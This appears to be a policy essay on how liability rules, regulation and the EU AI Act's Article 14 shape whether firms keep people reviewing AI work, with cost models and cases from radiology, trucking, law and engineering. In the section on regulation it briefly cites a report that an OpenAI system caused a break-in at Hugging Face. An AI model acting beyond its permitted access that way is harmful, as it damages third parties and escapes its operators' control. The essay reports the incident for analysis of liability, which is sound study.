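Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and a juror first put 80% of the fault on the deployer and 20% on the AI. If half of the AI's share moves to the victim, she recovers $90,000 in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars her claim, she recovers nothing, and the deployer's expected liability for that error falls to zero. The participants rarely changed their verdicts after learning about such rules, so jurors may still shift fault to the victim even when they know it reduces or eliminates her recovery.

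### Tools that show a firm its own risks

Some AI systems reveal existing dangers without doing dangerous work themselves. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) gives the example of a camera that guides a weeding robot and incidentally detects animal droppings among the vegetables. Once the farm has that information, it may have to stop the harvest or recall products. If it does neither and someone falls ill, the record will help to prove negligence. The paper draws on interviews with 66 researchers and people in or around the food industry, and reports that lawyers may advise firms that already comply with the law to avoid such tools.

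Only a few of the 66 interviewees raised the problem, and 45 of the 66 belonged to the research institute that funded the work. The interviews are evidence that the concern exists but don't establish how common it is. Miller and Tucker's study of hospitals is better evidence that firms avoid technology that leaves a record.

If victims can prove where they got ill, strict liability gives a firm a reason to find contamination before people get ill, because it would have to pay for every illness. Suppose contamination at a farm does $100,000 of harm a year. A free AI tool would lead the farm to spend $20,000 on precautions, which would cut the harm to $30,000.

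| Rule | Farm's cost without the tool | Farm's cost with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim recovers | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability, 10% recover without the tool's records and 50% with them | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Negligence, and the farm is careful given what it knows | $0 | $20,000 |

The farm adopts the tool only in the first row. American courts commonly apply strict liability to contaminated food, but people often can't tell which meal made them ill, so the second row may be the realistic one.

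### What firms say

Legal worries come up often in surveys but seldom rank first. The European Commission's 2020 survey, for which Ipsos telephoned 9,640 firms, is one of the few with a question specifically about liability. AIwire (2020) reports that 33% of firms called liability for damage a major external obstacle to AI, while 57% had trouble hiring people with the right skills and 52% cited the cost of the technology.

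Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked a broader question in 2025. Among firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 70% lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about data protection, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026). The 54% figure gives only limited support to the liability theory, because "legal consequences" could mean copyright, employment law or the AI Act as easily as damages. The percentages also leave out every firm that had already adopted AI or never thought about it. As a share of all large firms in the survey, the 54% figure falls to about 8% (see also Euronews, 2026). A 2026 European Central Bank paper lists the most common barriers as skills, then data, privacy and ethics, then incompatible computer systems, and doesn't include liability among them.

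There is little evidence from hospitals, although liability should matter more there. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review of research on physicians' attitudes, found only three studies (3%) that mentioned malpractice. German physicians in those studies expected AI to protect them from claims, while Dutch specialists saw legal uncertainty as a major drawback.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two thirds of US hospitals using Epic's records software had adopted AI that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Larger hospitals, non-profit hospitals and those with heavier workloads or stronger finances were more likely to have adopted it. These tools are a weak test of whether liability affects adoption, because a doctor can correct the notes before signing them. Comparing hospitals' use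 of diagnostic AI in states with and without damage caps would be a better test.

### Three occupations in late 2026

Radiologists, lorry drivers and lawyers all work mainly under negligence rules in the United States, yet AI has replaced different parts of their work.

| | Radiology | Lorry driving | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mode of work | A radiologist, often with AI | A human driver | A lawyer, often reviewing AI output |
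| Where AI works alone | Some normal scans in Europe | Some routes in the southern US | Parts of document review |
| Best explanation for people remaining | Regulation and payment | Technical limits and regulation | Licensing and court rules |

**Radiology.** The federal rule that a physician must interpret every mammogram is enough to explain why American clinics don't leave mammograms to AI. For other scans, payment also matters, because American insurers generally pay a fee for a doctor's interpretation. If the fee is $40 and the radiologist's time costs $30, a practice that replaces her with AI saves $30 but may lose the $40 fee, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

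Europe is a better place to look for the effect of liability, since regulators there have certified software to work alone. Vara's certificate is too recent to provide much evidence. But in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained one for software that reports normal chest X-rays, and radiologists still read most chest X-rays. Fear of claims may be part of the reason, along with national guidelines and the difficulty of reorganising a department. Negligence law could eventually encourage use of the software. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says that once professional guidelines cover AI, patients harmed by its absence could sue. Those guidelines might still require AI to assist radiologists rather than replace them.

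**Lorry driving.** Liability is probably a weaker explanation here than the largest jury awards make it seem, because its average cost per mile is low compared with a driver's. In 2018 a Houston jury ordered the haulage company Werner to pay about $90 million over a single crash, although the Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2025. Crashes involving large lorries kill roughly 5,500 people a year in the United States, over some 330 billion miles. If haulage firms paid $10 million for every death, whoever was at fault, it would cost them about 17 cents a mile. A driver costs close to a dollar a mile in pay and benefits.

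Suppose the automated system costs 50 cents a mile, leaving a net saving of 50 cents a mile when it replaces the driver. Driverless lorries could then be involved in four times as many deaths per mile before the extra liability used up that saving. The calculation leaves out injuries and damaged goods, which would lower the multiple, but it suggests that liability for ordinary crashes is an unlikely reason to keep millions of drivers.

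Regulation seems to explain where driverless lorries run better than liability does. Both Texas and California generally apply negligence to road accidents, but Texas has allowed driverless lorries by statute since 2017, while California's rules long excluded driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds. Aurora began its driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. A few weeks later, the lorry manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put someone back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said its system didn't need the observer.

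Damages can be a small part of what a company loses after an accident, as the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. California also suspended Cruise's permit, in part because regulators believed the company had withheld information, and this hurt the company more than the settlement. A year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

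Waymo carries passengers in several American cities without a human driver. Gao and Huang's index assigns zero to any activity that endangers life, which would rule out such a service.

Lawyers' use of AI varies with the task, although the same negligence rule covers all their work. When companies sue each other, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. In 2012 a federal judge in New York approved the use of software that learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample and then ranks the rest, so nobody has to read most of them. Lawyers can estimate the error rate by checking another sample, and one missed document seldom decides a case.

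A lawyer must sign a brief, and by signing she certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries. This rule keeps her involved, but it hasn't always made her check the brief. Since a New York court fined lawyers over invented citations in 2023, courts have dealt with hundreds of filings containing similar errors. People representing themselves submitted some of these filings, but lawyers signed many of them.

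Law firms that bill by the hour have another reason to keep people on a task, but it disappears when clients pay fixed fees. Companies that try to sell legal help without a lawyer face action from regulators before they face negligence claims. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

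### Makers that accept liability

If liability were the main thing holding back AI that works alone, products whose makers promise to cover that liability should spread quickly. Several makers have made this promise, mostly for narrow tasks.

Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but Volvo had no such car on sale. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022. Its Drive Pilot system let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, and the company said it would be responsible for accidents the system caused. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses its cars caused while parking themselves. Parking accidents happen at walking pace and mostly cause minor damage, so the promise costs BYD little.

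The medical example is more informative. Digital Diagnostics makes the system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. American regulators authorised it in 2018, and the company accepts responsibility for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. A family doctor who uses it usually can't interpret images of the retina, so her review would catch almost none of its errors, and the practical alternative is to send the patient to an eye specialist. Such tests have also had a billing code since 2021. Although the developer had dealt with liability, regulation and payment, the tests spread slowly. By mid-2023 there had been only tens of thousands of insurance claims for them, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics. Clinics had to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into an ordinary appointment.

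These makers chose the products for which they would accept liability, presumably those they trusted most. If such a product turns out to be safe or popular, its quality may explain both that outcome and the maker's promise to accept liability.

Waymo hardly needs to make such a promise, because it both develops and operates its own cars. Tesla has taken the opposite approach in the cars it sells to the public, telling drivers to supervise the system and remain responsible, but that hasn't always protected it. In 2025 a Miami jury put a third of the blame on Tesla for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot and had looked down for his phone. The verdict against the company came to about $243 million, including punitive damages.

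### Strict liability on its own

None of this evidence compares strict liability with negligence for the same technology. The implant suppliers feared legal costs as much as damages, and DuPont never lost a case. The states that capped damages did so within a negligence system, and the emergency doctors moved from negligence to a more lenient standard. In the experiments with doctors, participants mostly decided whether someone had been careful, which doesn't matter under strict liability. The studies therefore support the general idea that firms respond to the cost of being sued, but they don't show that strict liability would change the point at which a firm replaces people with AI.

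The nearest historical test is workers' compensation, which replaced negligence liability for workplace injuries in most American states between 1911 and 1920. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. A machine's owner can make it safer by adding a guard, but miners in that period worked out of sight of any supervisor, and their own care mattered more. But neither economist measured whether employers replaced workers with machines.

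Austria seems likely to apply the European product liability directive later than Germany, so researchers could compare how often clinics on each side of the border let AI report scans alone. They would need each clinic's error rates to separate the effect of the law from that of better software. A developer that sells the same product on the same terms in both countries would spoil the comparison, because the price Austrian clinics pay would then also cover liability in Germany.

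## How a lawmaker could set the point at which people stay involved

In the beam example, a practice that pays for all the harm it causes starts reviewing the AI's work when an error would do $3,600 of harm, and gives the whole calculation to an engineer when the harm would reach $13,333. A lawmaker can move both thresholds by changing who pays for errors, how much they pay, or what a firm must do before anything goes wrong.

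If a lawmaker wants to minimize the combined cost of work, review and harm, those two thresholds are already the right ones, and the lawmaker needs a rule that leads firms to adopt them. A lawmaker who wants people involved for another reason, such as fairness to victims, might accept a higher cost.

### What each instrument does

The table uses the same illustrative values as before. It assumes that victims recover in full and that firms can pay, except under compulsory insurance, which is meant for firms that can't.

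| Instrument | Review starts at | Engineer takes over at | What a court or regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every mode of work | $3,600 | $13,333 | The harm and its cause |
| Strict liability for AI only, negligence for people | $3,600 | $8,000 | The same, and whether the error was the AI's |
| Negligence, with review as due care | $1,800 | Never | Whether someone reviewed the work carefully |
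| Strict liability, with damages halved for reviewed use (a safe harbour) | $2,400 | $80,000 | The harm, its cause, and whether the review met the conditions |
| Strict liability with double damages | $1,800 | $6,667 | The harm, its cause, and how many victims recover |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $3,600 | $13,333 | The harm, its cause, and whether the firm is insured |
| A duty to review every output | Any harm | $13,333 under strict liability, otherwise never | Which uses need review, and whether the reviews are real |

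Strict liability for every mode leaves courts the least to decide, because the firm itself compares error rates, catch rates and the cost of review. However, firms review too little when many victims never recover damages. Doubling damages would correct this if half of the victims recovered them. If every victim already recovers damages, doubling them would lead firms to use people on jobs where they cost more than the harm they prevent. The right multiple also varies with the work, since a fallen balcony is much easier to notice than a tumour missed on a scan.

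Negligence law could also set the threshold at $3,600 if courts applied the Learned Hand formula, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A firm would then be negligent to skip an $18 review once an error would do more than $3,600 of harm. But the court would need to know how often the AI makes errors and how often the engineer catches them. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, adds that some checks may be close to impossible. If a hospital buys an AI because it sees patterns in a scan that doctors can't, a doctor may be unable to verify its answer at any reasonable cost, so a court might not find the hospital negligent for skipping the check.

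Under a safe harbour, a firm that meets conditions set in advance owes less or nothing. Fully protecting reviewed use would give the same thresholds as a negligence rule that counts review as due care, but firms would know before an accident that they were protected. The conditions determine what the public gets in return. Htin gives the example of a Texas law that protects developers who follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Compliance with a framework shows that a firm has procedures, not that those procedures stop errors. For reviewed use, a lawmaker could instead require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. The engineering practice could measure this by planting known errors among the calculations and recording how many the engineer finds.

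Compulsory insurance restores the thresholds for firms with few assets only if premiums depend on how the work is done. It also lets insurers block a use of AI by refusing to cover it. If insurers retreat from AI, as Allen fears, and none will cover unreviewed use, the insurance requirement would in effect ban that use, even though legislators never voted to.

### Why a duty ages and a price does not

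Suppose a law requires an engineer to review all 5,000 of a practice's calculations each year, at a cost of $90,000, and each error does $10,000 of harm on average. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the engineer catches half of the errors, the reviews stop 25 errors and prevent $250,000 of harm. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviews prevent only $25,000 of harm and still cost $90,000. If engineers also become less attentive because they rarely see an error, and their catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the reviews prevent only $10,000 of harm.

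Strict liability needs no amendment. As the error rate falls, so does the practice's expected liability, and the harm at which it starts reviewing rises from $3,600 to $36,000. If the practice starts using AI for a new and riskier kind of structure, its expected liability rises at once, whereas a duty that covers only listed uses won't apply to the new one until someone updates the list.

A price has this advantage only if it changes with the harm. A fixed charge of $50 for every unreviewed calculation would go out of date as quickly as a duty, and so would a cap on damages that legislators never raised with inflation. Strict liability that applies only to AI also goes out of date at the upper threshold, because the engineer keeps the most dangerous jobs however safe the AI becomes.

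A duty of human review will become outdated more slowly if the lawmaker gives it an expiry date or an exemption. For jobs with $10,000 of potential harm, review is worth its cost only while the AI's error rate is above 0.36%, so the law could exempt a practice that shows its rate is lower. Under the statistical rule Lonkar uses, about 830 test calculations without an error would show this with 95% confidence. The regulator would then have to judge the tests, decide whether they resemble real jobs and ask for new ones after each software update. A good exemption therefore requires much of the same hard-to-get knowledge that a negligence rule requires.

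### When regulation works better than liability

Liability acts after harm has happened, while regulation sets requirements in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which is better:

- whether firms or regulators know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm they might do
- whether firms might escape being sued
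- what each system costs to run

He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents and regulation suits major hazards to health and the environment. His analysis covers accidents in general, and for widely deployed AI, some of the four conditions favor liability while others favor regulation.

A firm knows more than a regulator about a particular job, since no regulator could keep track of every beam, and this is a reason to rely on liability for decisions about that job. But a regulator can know more than any one firm about rare faults in a model that many firms use. If an AI makes a harmful error once in 100,000 calculations, a practice that does 5,000 a year will see one about every 20 years. A regulator that collects reports from 1,000 such practices would see about 50 a year. Htin proposes a central database of this kind for major failures and near misses.

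The next two conditions favour regulation. One fault in a shared model can cause more harm than any single firm could pay for. Victims may also never find out who harmed them, and sometimes the firm doesn't know either. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. A less capable victim, or one whose losses appeared years later, might have had nobody to sue.

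Liability usually costs less to run than regulation. A regulator has to inspect firms whether or not they have harmed anyone, but a court examines a firm's care only after an accident. Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this makes negligence inherently cheaper to enforce. AI may narrow the gap, since software can automatically report which outputs a person opened, though not how carefully the person checked them.

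Regulators could therefore concentrate on the AI model, through testing before release and reports of failures, and rely mainly on liability to govern whether people stay involved in each job. Firms that can't pay damages are an exception. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds, in a formal model, that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

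A simple example shows why. On jobs with $10,000 of potential harm, suppose half of all practices use an AI that errs in 1% of cases and half use one that errs in 0.1%. An $18 review prevents $50 of expected harm at the first group and $5 at the second. The regulator can't tell the groups apart. In each group, a quarter of the practices have only $3,000 to lose. Compared with the best possible arrangement, the average avoidable cost per calculation is:

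- **$4.00** under strict liability alone, because practices with little to lose skip reviews that are worth paying for
- **$6.50** under a duty to review alone, because the practices with the better AI pay for reviews that prevent little
- **$1.63** under strict liability combined with a duty to review for practices that can't show enough assets or insurance

The ranking of strict liability alone and the duty alone depends on the numbers assumed. If half of the practices had little to lose, strict liability alone would cost $8.00, and the duty alone would still cost $6.50.

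### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known duty of human oversight, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, covers "high-risk" AI systems but does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty for the listed uses was originally due in August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance weren't ready. The EU published that regulation in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

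Article 14 is less demanding than the duty in the table. A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that they remain aware of automation bias. The article requires people to confirm each result only for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must then confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In other cases, a firm could comply by having a person watch the system and step in when needed, without approving every output.

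The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a safer AI could need lighter oversight. This flexibility should keep the article from going out of date as quickly. But a system stays on the high-risk list however few errors it makes, and someone must always be able to oversee it. The list also doesn't match the size of the harm very closely. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applications as an example of a high-risk use, while software that calculates the beams of an ordinary house doesn't obviously fit any of the categories.

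Enforcement will be difficult. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the article requires a person who can overrule the AI, but a regulator can see only that the firm appointed and trained someone. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, yet all 40 might have satisfied an inspector who looked at their training records. A fixed duty also does not maintain people's fallback skill unless it requires practice or tests.

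Responsibility for automation bias is also oddly assigned. The developer must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer largely determines how they work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on developers because the bias often comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and awareness alone won't fix these causes. For example, an engineer who has to approve 200 calculations in a morning may miss an error despite knowing about automation bias.

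The postponement gives legislators time to change the duty, but the Omnibus left it mostly as it was. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### The dispute over strict liability for AI

Supporters of strict liability like it because courts don't have to decide what a reasonable neural network looks like, and because firms pay less as their error rates fall. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, an existing category in American law, on the ground that it poses a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. In Shavell's model, too, strict liability is worth having because some harm remains even after due care.

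Critics reply that strict liability could delay technology that would save lives. As the comparison of drivers and carmakers showed, this criticism applies mainly to a rule that covers only AI, because a firm that also pays for its employees' errors has no reason to reject an AI that is safer and cheaper than they are. The criticism is harder to answer when nobody could have foreseen the danger. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, want developers to be strictly liable only for risks that are predictable given the state of the art. They argue that liability for other risks prevents few accidents and may deter a lot of useful activity, so a separate scheme should compensate the victims. A supporter of strict liability could answer that a developer who expects to pay for unknown dangers has more reason to look for them.

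Another concern is how liability would affect small developers and people who give their models away. Someone who publishes a model for free earns nothing from each use and can't see what people do with it, so they can't add expected damages to a price. Making the deployer liable avoids most of this problem. A practice then pays for a free model's errors just as it would for a commercial model's, and the free model remains attractive if it is accurate. It becomes less attractive if large companies promise to cover their customers' losses and a volunteer can't. The European product liability directive instead exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

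*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports the worry about open-source AI, as well as worries that strict liability might not work and that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. In the beam example, a developer that must pay for every fallen beam may not want to rely on each practice's reviewers, and could instead hire engineers and sell finished calculations itself. This could improve the choice between people and AI, because the company that pays for the errors would also choose the mode of work. It would therefore use the $3,600 and $13,333 thresholds without having to work out a price for each job. The drawback would be less competition, since a few AI companies might replace many engineering practices.

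Strict liability works only if firms can pay and victims can prove what caused the harm. Compulsory insurance is the usual way to ensure that firms can pay, though Li and colleagues say it is debatable whether the law should require it for risks as new as AI's. Causation is hard to prove, but victims who sue for negligence must prove it too, along with carelessness. Courts or legislators can make it easier to prove under either rule by requiring firms to keep and disclose records. Htin would go further in negligence cases and presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

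Supporters also disagree about who should be strictly liable. Li and colleagues would apply the rule to developers and to companies that keep an AI running by supplying data or cloud services. For deployers, they prefer negligence unless the possible harm is severe and the deployer has substantial control over the system. They reason that the more autonomous an AI is, the less its user can do to prevent an accident, so making the user pay would achieve little. This is true of a passenger in a driverless car, but it is less convincing for an engineering practice that decides whether to use the AI for a school's roof and whether an engineer will check the result. Such a practice might fall under their exception, because the possible harm is severe and the practice controls how it uses the AI.

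Under their general rule, the practice would pay for the AI's errors only through the developer's price. Even if that price reflected each job and mode exactly, it would produce only the thresholds in the second row of the table.

Some people who work on preventing AI catastrophes also oppose strict liability. They doubt the comparison with dynamite because everyone has seen and accepts dynamite's dangers, while experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They think it is unfair to make a developer pay for harm it did everything it could to prevent, when nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. They also think a high standard of care under negligence law could make developers equally careful. Judges have handled difficult engineering evidence before, and the law could require the developer to prove that it took care.

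The fairness argument is the weakest of these, because someone always bears the loss. If a careful developer doesn't pay, the victim usually does, and the victim had even less control over the model. Disagreement among experts is also less of a problem under strict liability than under a negligence standard, because a developer that causes no harm pays nothing and a court doesn't need to decide beforehand who is right about the danger. Moving the burden of proof to the developer would help victims considerably. But the court would still have to decide what counts as enough care, including when a person should have checked the AI's work, and developers would still have no financial reason to take more care than the court requires.

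### Delegating care as a wrong

All of these arguments treat liability as a way to reduce harm or spread its cost. Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, instead argues that accident law exists to make people take care of each other, which requires someone to notice another person, understand the situation and adjust in time to avoid an injury. A driver who does this badly is negligent, but a company that hands the whole task to a machine gives up the chance to do it at all. Tilley considers that a wrong in itself, even if the machine is efficient and rarely hurts anyone, and she would make the company strictly liable for any injuries the machine causes.

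If a person keeps control and the AI only assists, Tilley would apply negligence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face to security footage. The officers could have compared the two faces first, so a jury would ask whether they were careless not to. The Associated Press let software write and publish a story that mistook a split in Netflix's shares for a fall in their price. No editor saw the story before it was published, so under Tilley's rule the agency would be strictly liable.

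In the beam example, Tilley's rule gives the same thresholds as a negligence rule that treats review as due care, so the practice starts reviewing at $1,800. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, review would start at $18,000, still half the level at which it becomes worth its cost. Tilley could accept the extra reviews because she thinks they show respect for the people under the beam as well as preventing harm. But a $6 glance shows them little respect, and she suggests that courts may come to treat inattentive oversight as a fault, like any other carelessness.

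Where no one can usefully review the AI in real time, as in a driverless taxi, Tilley's rule again creates a mismatch between drivers and carmakers. The company pays for every injury the AI causes, while a careful human driver pays for none. Tilley accepts that driverless cars may become safer than human drivers but would still keep the distinction. A pedestrian might well prefer the safer car. The rule also treats victims unequally, because two people with the same broken leg would have different rights depending on whether a person or an AI was driving. Li and colleagues think the treatment of accident victims should not depend on whether an AI was involved. Tilley would answer that the careful driver at least paid attention to the person he hit.

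Part of her argument relies on the claim that software can't put people and events in context as a human can, which was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. The rest doesn't depend on what AI can do, because a company that delegates the work to AI has still chosen not to have a person take care.

A lawmaker who adopted Tilley's rule would have to define when a community has accepted a technology, because from then on using it is no longer a wrong and negligence applies. She therefore defends the American exception for common activities, which Shavell wants to abolish. But she warns courts not to mistake widespread use for consent, since pedestrians can't choose a crossing without driverless cars. Likewise, a woman whose only local screening clinic lets an AI clear her scan has no choice unless the clinic tells her and offers a radiologist instead.
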